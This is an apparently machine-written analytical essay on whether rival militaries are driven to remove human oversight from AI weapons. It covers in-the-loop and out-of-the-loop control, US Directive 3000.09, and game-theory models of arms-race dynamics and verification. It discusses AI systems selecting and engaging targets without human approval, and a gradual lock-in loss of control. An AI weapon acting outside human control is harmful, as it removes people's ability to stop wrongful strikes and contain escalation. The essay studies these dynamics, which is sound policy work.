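# Reciprocal erosion of human oversight between rival users of military AI

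## Human oversight of military AI and the choice rivals face

Human oversight of military AI means a person's real ability to understand, approve, change or stop a decision that an AI system has made or proposed. Armed forces use AI to suggest targets, steer drones in the last stretch of an attack and shoot down incoming missiles, but they differ in how much they leave to people. A force that takes people out of a decision may gain speed, and its rivals may then feel they must do the same.

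Suppose two armies face each other along a front. Each flies drones that recognise vehicles by camera, and each requires an officer to look at the image and approve before a drone attacks, which takes perhaps half a minute. Then one army drops this requirement and lets its drones attack anything inside a marked zone that matches a list of targets. The drones hit vehicles that used to reach cover while the officer was still looking, and they keep attacking when the enemy jams the radio link. Presumably they also hit some things that an officer would have spared. The other army's commanders must then decide whether to keep their own rule.

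Something like the first step in reciprocal erosion, in which one side loosens human oversight, has already happened. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) described an attack about two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten autonomous drones came down on a field and killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets. The attack alone does not show whether the other side loosens its own rules in response.

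### In, on and out of the loop

When a person is *in the loop*, the system acts only after that person approves. When a person is *on the loop*, the system acts unless that person stops it. When people are *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can step in first. The drones in the example went straight from having a person in the loop to having everyone out of it. If an officer had kept a live picture and a working stop button, that officer would still have been on the loop.

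An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in Klare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (2019), is nearly the same and covers weapons with or without a human supervisor. The Phalanx gun on US warships can fire by itself at incoming missiles, but Klare pointed out that operators are always present to take over and that the gun cannot go looking for targets. Israel's Harpy drone, by contrast, circles over an area for hours, searching for enemy radars to destroy. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists both among weapons that can, under set conditions, engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot, and treats such autonomy as about fifty years old.

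So there was no single day when armies crossed from human control to machine control. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on this policy, and Lauren Kahn argued that autonomy is a spectrum, and that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous (*The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026). They think the confusion causes practical problems, and that the public break between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in 2026 was partly about what each side meant by an autonomous weapon.

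A rule can put a person in the loop without giving that person any oversight. If a targeting system sends one officer 180 candidates an hour, the officer has twenty seconds for each, which is long enough to press a button but probably too short to check the picture against anything else. Critics raised this worry at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Their warning is weaker evidence than a measurement of how long approvals actually take. Similarly, a supervisor on the loop who has one second to hit the stop button is effectively out of the loop. An army can therefore loosen oversight by rewriting its rule or by keeping the rule while the practice lapses, and a rival will find the second much harder to notice.

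### Which decisions are at stake

The officer in the example approves an engagement, meaning the release of a weapon against a particular target. Other decisions come earlier. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Horowitz and Kahn distinguished between the decision to begin an operation, the choice of targets during it, and the use of a given weapon. Militaries use AI to help choose targets through "decision support" systems, which recommend targets to commanders. US Central Command used one of these systems, Maven, in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran.

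Horowitz and Kahn hold that decision support systems are not weapons, since people still decide which targets to pass on. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues instead that the whole AI-run chain from finding a target to striking it should itself count as a weapon system. The CSIS position has some merit for judging oversight, because if the person who approves a strike knows only what the software supplied about the target, the software has already made most of the decision.

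Diplomats have not settled the point either. In September 2026 a UN group of governmental experts agreed by consensus to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by the human operating it. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Aurel Sari points out that "capable", read literally, could cover a sensor or an analysis program merely because it might feed data to a weapon. It is unclear whether the experts intended this.

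Militaries first handed firing decisions to machines in air defence. The Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns, which the United States fielded in the 1980s, can detect and fire at a threat faster than any human, so requiring approval for each shot would give up some of the protection. They also usually target objects, such as missiles, rather than people on the ground.

Cyber operations raise a similar problem of speed, but the main US rule on autonomous weapons does not apply to them. A mistake would do the most harm in a decision to use nuclear weapons, and AI can affect that decision even if no one hands it to a machine. In Klare's example, a swarm of unmanned vessels trails a submarine that carries nuclear missiles, and the captain might fire the missiles for fear of losing them. The captain would still make the decision, but under pressure from machines that other people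 released.

### What a written standard looks like

The US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its January 2023 text requires that weapons with autonomous functions be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person in the loop. Unless it belongs to an exempt class, a new autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding.

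The exemptions follow the practice described above. An operator-supervised system that defends a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack is exempt from the senior review if it selects and engages only "materiel" targets, meaning objects rather than people. Weapons that never select their own targets are also exempt.

The directive is less strict than people often assume. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons and that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) observed that the revision left the central sentence unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity that dated from 2012.

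One argument for the loose wording is that an "appropriate" level of judgment can be low for a gun that shoots at missiles and high for a drone that targets people. Requiring approval in every case would have outlawed weapons that sailors depend on. But American practice could change a great deal without any change to the wording, so a rival would find no evidence of the shift in the text. "Meaningful human control", the phrase that many states prefer in international talks, has the same weakness. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) blamed the word "meaningful" for much of the failure to agree on rules.

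The text may change soon. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

### Reciprocal erosion and independent loosening

If the second army also drops its approval rule six months after the first, the first army's decision may not be the cause, even though the sequence suggests it is.

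In *reciprocal erosion*, one side loosens oversight because its rival has done so or because it expects the rival to. In *independent loosening*, both sides loosen for reasons of their own, and the result only looks reciprocal. Telling them apart requires working out what the second army would have done if the first had kept its rule. The timing of the changes isn't enough to establish this. Two armies that each expect the other to loosen oversight may drop their rules in the same week, which is reciprocal erosion even though neither visibly moved first. An army may also drop its rule a year after its rival without either having influenced the other, for example because both bought the same cheap chips.

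Jamming can cause independent loosening, even in a war between rivals. Horowitz explained in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview, that some Ukrainian weapons can finish an attack alone if they lose their data link in the last kilometre. The enemy does the jamming, but its own standard of oversight doesn't affect the pressure to let weapons do this. An opponent who required three signatures for every strike would create the same pressure if it also jammed radios.

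Klare saw both processes at work in 2019. He judged that the United States and other countries were acting largely on what their own forces wanted. The US Navy, for instance, hoped to buy hundreds of robotic vessels for the price of one destroyer, which would also make losses less costly. He also found that planners were watching their competitors, and he cited a 2018 warning from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, that the army might feel compelled to build fully autonomous weapons if an enemy fielded comparable ones. That warning clearly describes reciprocal erosion, but it was only a forecast.

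Governments' stated motives are little help in judging whether they are reacting to a rival. Trump wrote in the June 2026 memorandum that competitors were using military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". In the same passage he complained of bureaucracy under earlier administrations and set the goal of technical superiority over adversaries. A government that wanted the weapons anyway would have good reason to mention the enemy, so its explanation would read much like that of a government reacting to one.

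Reciprocal and independent erosion call for different remedies. If erosion is reciprocal, a government can slow it by changing what its rival does or believes, for example by reaching an agreement or showing that its own officers still approve strikes. Even correcting a false rumour could help. If erosion is independent, these steps will do little, because each side would want to drop oversight even if it were certain that the other had kept it. Addressing the reasons for dropping oversight would make more sense, for example with radio links that survive jamming or displays that let an officer check a target faster. A government that misjudges which kind of erosion it faces may spend years seeking an agreement that its rival has no use for, or give up on one that both sides would have honoured.

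### Keep or drop

Game theory can model what each side wants. Two rivals each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to *keep* human oversight or *drop* it. Four letters stand for how well one side does in each possible outcome.

| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| **This side keeps** | R | S |
| **This side drops** | T | P |

T is a side's payoff when only it drops human oversight, R when both sides keep it, P when both drop it, and S when only the other side drops it. The payoffs include everything a side cares about, including battles won, its own troops hit by mistake, civilians killed and wars that grow out of control. The order of the four payoffs matters far more than their size, and three orders come up often.

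| Game | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Deadlock | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by dropping human oversight, whatever its rival does. A side that drops it gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival drops it too. Both sides therefore drop oversight and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept it. An agreement to keep oversight would benefit both sides, but each would be tempted to break it.

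The **stag hunt** is named for hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. If the rival keeps oversight, keeping it earns 4 and dropping it earns 3, but if the rival drops oversight, keeping it earns 0 and dropping it earns 2. Each side does best by matching its rival, so mutual keeping and mutual dropping are both stable, and which one results depends on trust. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps oversight, keeping it earns 4*p* on average and dropping it earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Keeping is better only when *p* is above two thirds. A side that most prefers both sides keeping oversight will therefore still drop it if it thinks the chance that its rival will keep it is 60 percent.

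**Deadlock** has the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma, but with R and P exchanged. Each side again does better by dropping oversight, whatever its rival does. But now both sides prefer dropping it together, since they get 3 each instead of the 1 they would get if both kept it, so they have nothing to bargain over.

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each side would drop oversight whatever its rival did. The one-shot game is therefore a poor fit for reciprocal erosion, though people tend to describe the erosion as a prisoner's dilemma. Of the three games, only the stag hunt makes a side's best choice depend on what it expects its rival to do, although a prisoner's dilemma can produce the same dependence if the sides meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's moves. Deadlock is the purest case of independent loosening. From the outside, it looks identical to a one-shot prisoner's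 dilemma, since both armies have dropped oversight in each. One could tell the two games apart by offering both sides a bargain that neither could cheat on and seeing whether they took it.

The two sides need not have the same preferences, either. Suppose the first army in the example has deadlock preferences and the second has those of the stag hunt. The first drops its rule for its own reasons, independently of the second. The second would have kept its rule if the first had, but now drops it in response, so only its loosening is reciprocal.

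There are some hints that major powers lean towards deadlock. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in 2023 that many delegations put human control first and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain in 2026. This evidence is fairly weak, because a state caught in a prisoner's dilemma might also refuse to sign a declaration it expected its rivals to ignore, while still wanting a bargain it could verify.

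A choice between keeping and dropping human oversight is a simplification, because autonomy comes in degrees and an army can keep a rule on paper while its officers approve everything without checking it. It is safer to draw a separate payoff table for each kind of decision. Two rivals might be in deadlock over air defence, where both are glad to let machines fire at missiles, and in a stag hunt over nuclear launch.

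The literature contains three views of the whole problem, which differ partly over which game the rivals are in. Some think that a state must follow a rival that drops oversight, because S, keeping oversight alone, is the worst outcome in all three games. Others think that mutual restraint can hold. For that, R (both keep oversight) must be worth more than P (both drop it), which rules out deadlock, and the game must be either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma that goes on long enough for a violation now to hurt the violator later. Those who think that a state should keep oversight regardless reject the ranking that all three games share. They hold that S is worth more than P, so an army is better off keeping its officers in the decision even against a rival that has dropped its own. That dispute is partly about facts, such as how many battles the faster army would win and how many of its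 own soldiers it would kill by mistake, and partly about whether a state's duties to civilians belong in a table of payoffs at all.

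## The case that dropping oversight forces rivals to follow

Robert Work, who did much to bring AI into the US armed forces as deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if "our competitors go to Terminators" and those machines make bad decisions, but make them faster. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, quoted the question on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Work was worried that a rival could gain by taking people out of decisions even if the decisions got worse.

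Work did not want this to happen. According to Breaking Defense's *Iron Man, Not Terminator* (2016), he preferred the model of Iron Man, a film hero whose software helps him but leaves him in control "in all matters". Sauer's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), an article in favour of a ban, quotes Work at a Washington Post event that March: "We will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision." He made an exception for things that happen faster than a human can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He added that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate, and that the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" how it would compete. A news report, *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016), took this as a hint that the policy could change.

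The exception for fighting "faster than human reaction time" may matter more than the rule. As weapons on both sides get faster, the exception covers more of the fighting, and more decisions pass to machines under the same policy. Work later told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, that no human can keep up with war at machine speed, "so you've got to delegate to machines". He may have changed his mind, but this also follows from what he said in 2016 if enough of the war runs at that speed.

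### Speed and jamming

When an officer must approve an attack, it takes time to send the officer an image of the target, for the officer to examine it, and to send the order back. Brecher, Niemi and Hill (2016), in *My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics*, argued that this delay could decide a war. Two of them were US Army colonels, one retired, and the third taught at the Army War College. They drew on John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the loop sooner can act while its enemy is still responding to a situation that has passed, so an inferior weapon can beat a superior one.

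A duel with invented numbers illustrates the advantage of attacking first. Two drone batteries detect each other at the same moment, and each has time for one attack. One attacks immediately and hits 70 percent of the time. The other waits half a minute for an officer's approval and would hit 95 percent of the time, but it can attack only if the first one misses. The fast battery wins 70 percent of these duels and the slow one wins 0.3 × 0.95, or about 29 percent. The fast battery would stay ahead until its accuracy fell below about 49 percent. So Work's worry is at least coherent. But the example leaves out what the fast battery hits by mistake, and it assumes a duel in which both sides detect each other at once, without showing how often real combat looks like that.

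Large drone attacks add to the pressure to drop oversight. *Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins, 2018), a paper by a US Air Force major at the Naval War College, describes an attack by thirteen explosive drones on two Russian bases in Syria. Russia stopped most of them. Heins thought that 1,300 would almost certainly have overwhelmed its defences, and that an attack of that size would take more resources but no new technology. An officer can perhaps judge thirteen incoming drones one by one, but not 1,300.

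Human control also depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam, hijack, or use to find the weapon. Heins concluded that a rule requiring live human supervision doesn't fit a war in which both sides contest the airwaves. Brecher and colleagues thought that a force relying on human control would need total confidence in its communications. More recently, CSIS wrote that most of today's drones are useless once they lose the link.

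People who hold this view usually treat speed and jamming as one argument, but the two affect the payoffs differently. An officer who takes half a minute to decide puts their army at little disadvantage if the enemy's officer takes as long, so slowness lowers S (the payoff for being the only side to keep oversight) but hardly affects R (the payoff when both sides keep it). Jamming lowers both, whatever the enemy's standard of oversight. Severe enough jamming would push R below P (the payoff when both sides drop oversight) and turn the game into deadlock, in which neither army forces the other to drop oversight. The claim that one side's choice forces the other's therefore rests mainly on speed.

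### Why both sides end up worse off

Speed helps an army only if it is faster than its opponent, so two armies that both remove their officers from decisions may gain nothing on each other. They also share a new danger, which Scharre compared to that in stock markets, where algorithms trade in milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes too fast for people to prevent. Exchanges installed circuit breakers that halt trading, but nobody can pause a war this way. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) reported that Chinese military academics had speculated about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions.

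Brecher and colleagues called the situation "a sort of prisoner's dilemma". In their account, neither side wants fully autonomous weapons, because people might lose control of them, but each would rather take that risk than suffer a decisive defeat. They also wrote that the dilemma depends on imperfect information, and that players who know each other's options and choices are much more likely to cooperate. That is true of a stag hunt but not of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the situation they describe, in which both sides would rather keep oversight but neither dares to, is a stag hunt. The mistake matters because reassuring a rival can work in a stag hunt but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by dropping oversight whatever the other does.

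Heins argued more bluntly that if an adversary automated killing to get ahead of American reactions, the United States would have "no choice but to similarly implement automation" or risk losing the engagement. He compared this to the machine gun. In 1893, in what is now Zimbabwe, 300 colonial police with five machine guns killed some 2,000 Matabele attackers and lost five men, yet European commanders were slow to learn from this before the First World War. The example is good evidence that an army can suffer terribly for ignoring a weapon, but weaker evidence about oversight, because people aimed those guns.

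Many opponents of autonomous weapons accept the same reasoning. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) quotes a 2015 open letter in which AI and robotics researchers warned that if any major power pushed ahead, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Sauer wrote that a leading country fielding such weapons would "certainly prompt others to follow". He concluded that states should agree on a ban before anyone starts, whereas Brecher and colleagues concluded that the United States should build the weapons. Agreement between such different people is some evidence for the reasoning, but perhaps less than it seems, because a campaigner for a ban has as much motive as a military planner to predict that the first deployment will set off a race.

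In all three games, each side also does better when its rival keeps human oversight, whether or not it keeps its own. Scharre told the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on watch in 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would be much larger, distrusted the new system, and told his superiors that it was malfunctioning. The United States had a large stake in a person being on watch in that bunker. Even a government that plans to drop its own oversight should want its enemy to keep human oversight, but that preference alone does not make the enemy keep it.

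### Why fear is enough

The two-thirds threshold for keeping oversight in the stag hunt comes from comparing two mistakes. A side that keeps oversight against a rival that drops it gets S instead of P, and loses 2. A side that drops oversight against a rival that would have kept it gets T (dropping alone) instead of R, and loses 1. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps oversight, keeping it is the better bet when

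*p*(R − T) > (1 − *p*)(P − S),

which rearranges to

*p* > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)] = 2 / (1 + 2) = 2/3.

Work's question is about the size of P − S. If being the only side to keep oversight meant losing the war rather than some vehicles, S might be −6 instead of 0. Wrongly trusting the rival would then lower a government's payoff by 8, and the threshold would rise to 8/9, or about 89 percent, which is more confidence than most governments have in an enemy's intentions.

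The rival makes the same calculation, which makes both sides more likely to drop oversight. Suppose each side sees a 25 percent chance that the other wants to drop oversight regardless. Each then puts the chance that the other will keep it at 75 percent, which is above two thirds, so both would keep their rules. But a rival that would like to keep oversight may still drop it out of distrust. If each side puts the chance of that at 15 percent, its estimate that the other will keep oversight falls to 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64 percent. That is below two thirds, so both drop their rules, even if neither wanted to or provoked the other.

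Work's view of the likely rival lowered the estimate further. The Daily Herald reported his suggestion that authoritarian regimes might like weapons that act independently because these would concentrate the power to act in a few leaders. Brecher and colleagues quoted him as saying that such regimes think people "cannot be trusted", and that the Soviet Union had planned a completely automated system for finding and striking targets. If Work was right, such a rival would drop oversight for its own reasons, and only the United States would be responding to the other side.

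Such beliefs can be badly wrong. Brecher and colleagues predicted in 2016 that battalions of autonomous Russian machines would be on the battlefield in 2018. Years after 2018, CSIS judged that nobody had yet fielded a machine that could take a goal and handle everything from route to strike by itself, although Russia had come closest. If the United States had dropped its oversight rule because of the 2016 forecast, it would have been responding to a force that did not exist, and its own autonomous weapons would have given Russia a reason to follow.

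This is why some writers who doubt that there is an AI arms race still worry about the effects of believing in one. CNAS (2019) argued that the real danger was that the perception of a race would prompt every country to rush out unsafe systems. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* denies that there is a race but warns that competitors who believe in one may still cut corners on testing.

### Anticipation

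Weapons take years to design, so an army cannot wait to see what its rival does. If an officer is to approve drone attacks ten years from now, planners have to plan for the radio link, the control station and the crew now. They therefore match the rival they expect to face. The Cipher Brief's *The Global Race to Produce AI-Driven War Machines* reports that the US Air Force aims to have more than 1,000 unmanned combat aircraft. Senior officials told the publication that such goals came partly from knowing that rivals were on similar paths. However, a person can still approve an unmanned aircraft's attacks.

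China may be another case. Heins noted that it was among the first states to call for a ban, in 2016, but later shifted to favouring "responsible use". He thought China probably wanted to avoid a disadvantage if its rivals kept developing the weapons. That is plausible, but he was guessing at China's motive from the outside.

Much of this preparation is hedging. A government may build a drone that can attack by itself, in case it needs that ability one day, and still require an officer's approval. Sauer pointed out that switching to full autonomy could eventually take only a change in software, so a rival looking at the drone would have trouble telling whether the government was hedging or had decided to remove the officer. Defensive systems raise the same difficulty. Heins recommended that the United States begin with defence, which leaders and voters accept more easily. But a swarm built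 to protect an aircraft carrier could, Heins observed, harass an enemy's carrier with minimal reprogramming, so a cautious enemy would plan for that use.

Brecher and colleagues proposed that the United States acquire autonomous weapons, to discourage rivals from using them or investing more in them and to gain leverage over what other states build. But if one side's weapons force the other to follow, American weapons should force Russia and China to follow. Brecher and colleagues partly conceded this, since they expected states with such weapons to race to make them more sophisticated, which would make a loss of human control more likely. A treaty might prevent such a race, but it could come too late. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that negotiations take time and that AI may have advanced before the talks end.

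Anticipation does not always lead armed forces to drop oversight. Scharre said they are often conservative about big changes, partly because nobody knows what works until there is a war. He also said senior American officers generally want to keep people in the loop.

### Lock-in

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a society could lose control of its AI through many small decisions that are each sensible. People rely on AI to keep up with competitors who do the same, and they gradually lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Most of the account concerns the economy, but the paper also argues, more briefly, that a modern military without AI would be no match for its rivals, so governments could not risk removing it.

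An army that drops its rule requiring human approval would find the rule hard to restore. It has less use for officers trained to check images, so it stops training them. It buys drones without the radio link, which are presumably cheaper, and its tactics come to assume an instant response. To restore the rule, the army would have to pay for training and radio-linked drones again and change its tactics, and it would be slower than its enemy in the meantime.

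In the stag hunt, if restoring oversight lowers a side's payoff by *c*, restoring it earns 4*p* − *c* and going without it still earns 2 + *p*, so the threshold rises from 2/3 to (2 + *c*)/3. The threshold is 83 percent when *c* is 0.5 and 100 percent when *c* is 1. At 100 percent, neither side has a reason to go back, however much it trusts the other, although both once preferred to keep oversight. Each side would also have spent years watching the other do without it. A one-year scare could therefore leave both armies without oversight for decades.

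Hendrycks and colleagues support their claim of lock-in more with reasoning than with military cases, and Sauer's point about the software switch weakens it. If autonomy is only a setting, an army can change it back, provided that the links and crews still exist. A government could keep paying for them, but a defence ministry looking for savings would have reason to cut them because they would have little to do.

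### What would have to be true

A state has to follow its rival only if removing the officer brings a real military advantage, which is a large part of P − S. If an army that keeps its officers does as well against an autonomous enemy as one that has removed them, P − S is zero and so is the threshold. A side with stag-hunt preferences would then keep its rule if there were any chance that its rival would too.

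The argument also requires that each side cannot see the other drop oversight, or cannot punish it for doing so. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, lists five conditions for such a trap, including that defecting is always advantageous and that enforcement is difficult. Dasdan says repeated dealings can sustain cooperation only if the players are patient, the game has no end and all actions are perfectly observable. These conditions are stricter than game theory requires. Dasdan's evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. That is a race in drone numbers, and it does not show that either army removed people from decisions because the other had.

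Hendrycks and colleagues likewise call reciprocal restraint "implausible", because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities and nobody could verify that a rival had given them up. But they were discussing a pause in AI development, not a rule about who approves a strike. Brecher and colleagues pointed to the limits that naval treaties of the 1930s placed on submarine warfare. They say the United States and Germany each abandoned these limits in wartime as soon as it suited their interests, which seems to fit independent loosening at least as well as reciprocal erosion.

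Finally, the argument assumes that a state has no sufficient reason of its own to keep oversight. Sauer noted that armies already have one, since autonomous weapons might kill their own side's troops faster than anyone could intervene. Scharre added that soldiers told to defend themselves without starting a war will work out what that means on the spot, but he doubted that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way. He expected strong pressure to take people out of the loop in some kinds of combat, but still thought human control was very important for keeping a crisis from escalating. The argument could therefore apply to shooting down missiles but not to a standoff like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

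## The case that mutual restraint can enforce itself

Two armies on the same front can respond to each other's choices, unlike the players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If one takes its officers out of decisions about drone attacks this month, the other can do the same next month, and both will then fight that way for as long as the war lasts. A government that expects this has a selfish reason to keep its officers involved, even if removing them would help it today.

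Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, made this argument well known in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He ran two computer tournaments in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* recounts that both were won by tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Keohane, in *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), asked what reciprocity could do for governments, which have no common authority to enforce their agreements.

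### How repetition changes the choice

Take the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from before: 5 for dropping oversight alone (T), 3 when both sides keep it (R), 1 when both drop it (P) and 0 for keeping it alone (S). Suppose each side keeps oversight until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a side values the next round relative to this one. It can also stand for the chance of another round, as in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, in which case the game lasts 1/(1 − *d*) rounds on average.

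A side that keeps oversight gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − *d*). A side that drops it gets T once and P in every round after that, or T + *d*P/(1 − *d*). Keeping oversight is at least as good when

*d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

So restraint can hold even if the two sides expect only two rounds. But the result depends heavily on T, the value of dropping oversight first. If T were 9 instead of 5, because the surprise nearly decided the war, the threshold would be 6/8, or 3/4, and the sides would have to expect at least four rounds.

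A round here is the time a rival needs to notice a violation and respond to it. Suppose a war has a 10 percent chance of ending in any month. If the rival responds within a month, *d* is 0.9. If the response takes six months, *d* is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. At seven months, *d* falls below 1/2 and restraint fails. With T at 9, restraint holds if the delay is two months but fails if it is three. A rival's slow procurement could therefore undermine restraint about as badly as a short war would.

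Repetition makes restraint possible, but it doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to drop oversight in every round whatever happens, each does best to drop it too. What repetition really does is turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. At *d* = 0.9, two sides that both follow the rule average 3 per round. A side that drops oversight against a rule-follower averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, two sides that drop it from the start average 1, and a rule-follower facing such a rival gets 0 once and then 1, for an average of 0.9. These four numbers have the order of a stag hunt, so the earlier formula for trust applies:

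*p* > (1 − 0.9) / [(3 − 1.4) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.1/1.7, or about 6 percent.

In the one-shot stag hunt, a side had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would show restraint. In the repeated game it needs very little trust, because it suffers only one bad round if the trust is misplaced and benefits for the rest of the war if it is justified. The two governments that dropped rules both wanted to keep, because each put the other's chance of restraint at 64 percent, would have kept them in this game. This seems to be the best answer to the argument that fear alone can start the erosion, though it assumes that both sides expect a long contest.

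### When a violation can go unnoticed

So far, each side sees at once what the other has done. Suppose instead that a side secretly drops oversight, and that its rival notices with probability *q* in each round. Until then the violator gets T per round, and afterwards both sides get P for good. The total value of violating, *V*, is

*V* = T + *d*[*q*P/(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)*V*].

Restraint requires that *V* be no greater than R/(1 − *d*). Solving for *q* gives

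*q* ≥ (T − R)(1 − *d*) / [*d*(R − P)].

With the usual payoffs this reduces to (1 − *d*)/*d*. The last column below gives the trust that restraint needs when detection is certain.

| Discount factor | Expected rounds | Chance of detection needed per round | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.33 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.11 | 6% |

At *d* = 0.9, a rival that misses the violation in eight rounds out of nine still deters it. People who say that nobody could verify such a rule tend to assume a much stronger requirement. At *d* = 0.6, the rival has to catch the violation in two rounds out of three. If T is 9, the required detection probability triples, to 0.33 at *d* = 0.9 and to 2 at *d* = 0.6. A probability can't exceed 1, so in the second case even perfect detection would not deter the violation.

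The formula assumes that the chance of detection is the same in every round, that the rival responds in the next round and never relents, and that it never accuses an innocent side. It also assumes that the violator collects the full T until the rival catches it, although an army that loosened oversight quietly enough to escape notice might gain less. The threshold is the same for a violator that stops after one round, provided the rival can catch it only in that round, because a violation worth committing once would be worth committing again in the next round. Whether a rival could detect even one violation in nine depends on what evidence an officer's approval leaves.

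### False alarms and forgiveness

The assumption about innocent sides is the least realistic of these. Drones malfunction, crews disobey orders, and an army under attack may mistake a quick human decision for a machine's. If the response to a violation is permanent, a single false alarm ends restraint for both sides. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per round, the chance that restraint survives 20 rounds is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. At *d* = 0.9, the same false-alarm rate lowers the average value of the agreement from 3 to about 2.4.

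One remedy is to wait for more evidence. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) proves that cooperation can survive imperfect monitoring if each player tests statistically for violations and punishes only after the test detects one. The test must rarely flag innocent players or miss guilty ones. For an army, the drawback is that a violator would keep its advantage while its rival gathered data.

Another remedy is to punish for a shorter time. Under tit-for-tat, a side that drops oversight for one round and then restores it faces one round of retaliation. It gains T − R = 2 at first, then loses 3*d* by getting S instead of R. The threat therefore deters the violation only if *d* is at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 for permanent punishment, so the milder punishment needs a longer future to work.

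Strict tit-for-tat also works badly when there are accidents. Suppose both sides are keeping oversight and one side's drone attacks without approval because of a software fault. The other side drops oversight in the next round. The first side has resumed oversight by then, but it sees a violation and retaliates in the following round, so the two sides alternate between scores of 5 and 0. A second accident breaks this cycle. If the side about to retaliate fails to do so, both sides return to keeping oversight, but if the side about to keep oversight drops it by mistake, neither side keeps it until another accident occurs.

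Over a long enough time, the sides spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual restraint, a quarter in mutual dropping and half in alternation. The average payoff is

(R + S + T + P)/4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

According to *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, two tit-for-tat players who make errors do no better in the long run than two players who choose at random. This result does not depend on the error rate, because rarer errors make every phase of play last longer, including the phases of defection. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, also showed that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

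Molander's solution was some unconditional generosity, meaning that a side sometimes lets a violation pass. There is a limit to how often it can do this before its rival has an incentive to exploit it. Suppose it forgives with probability *g*, and the future matters almost as much as the present. A rival that violates once gains T − R = 2. It then faces retaliation with probability 1 − *g*, which costs it R − S = 3. Deterrence requires

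3(1 − *g*) ≥ 2, so *g* ≤ 1/3.

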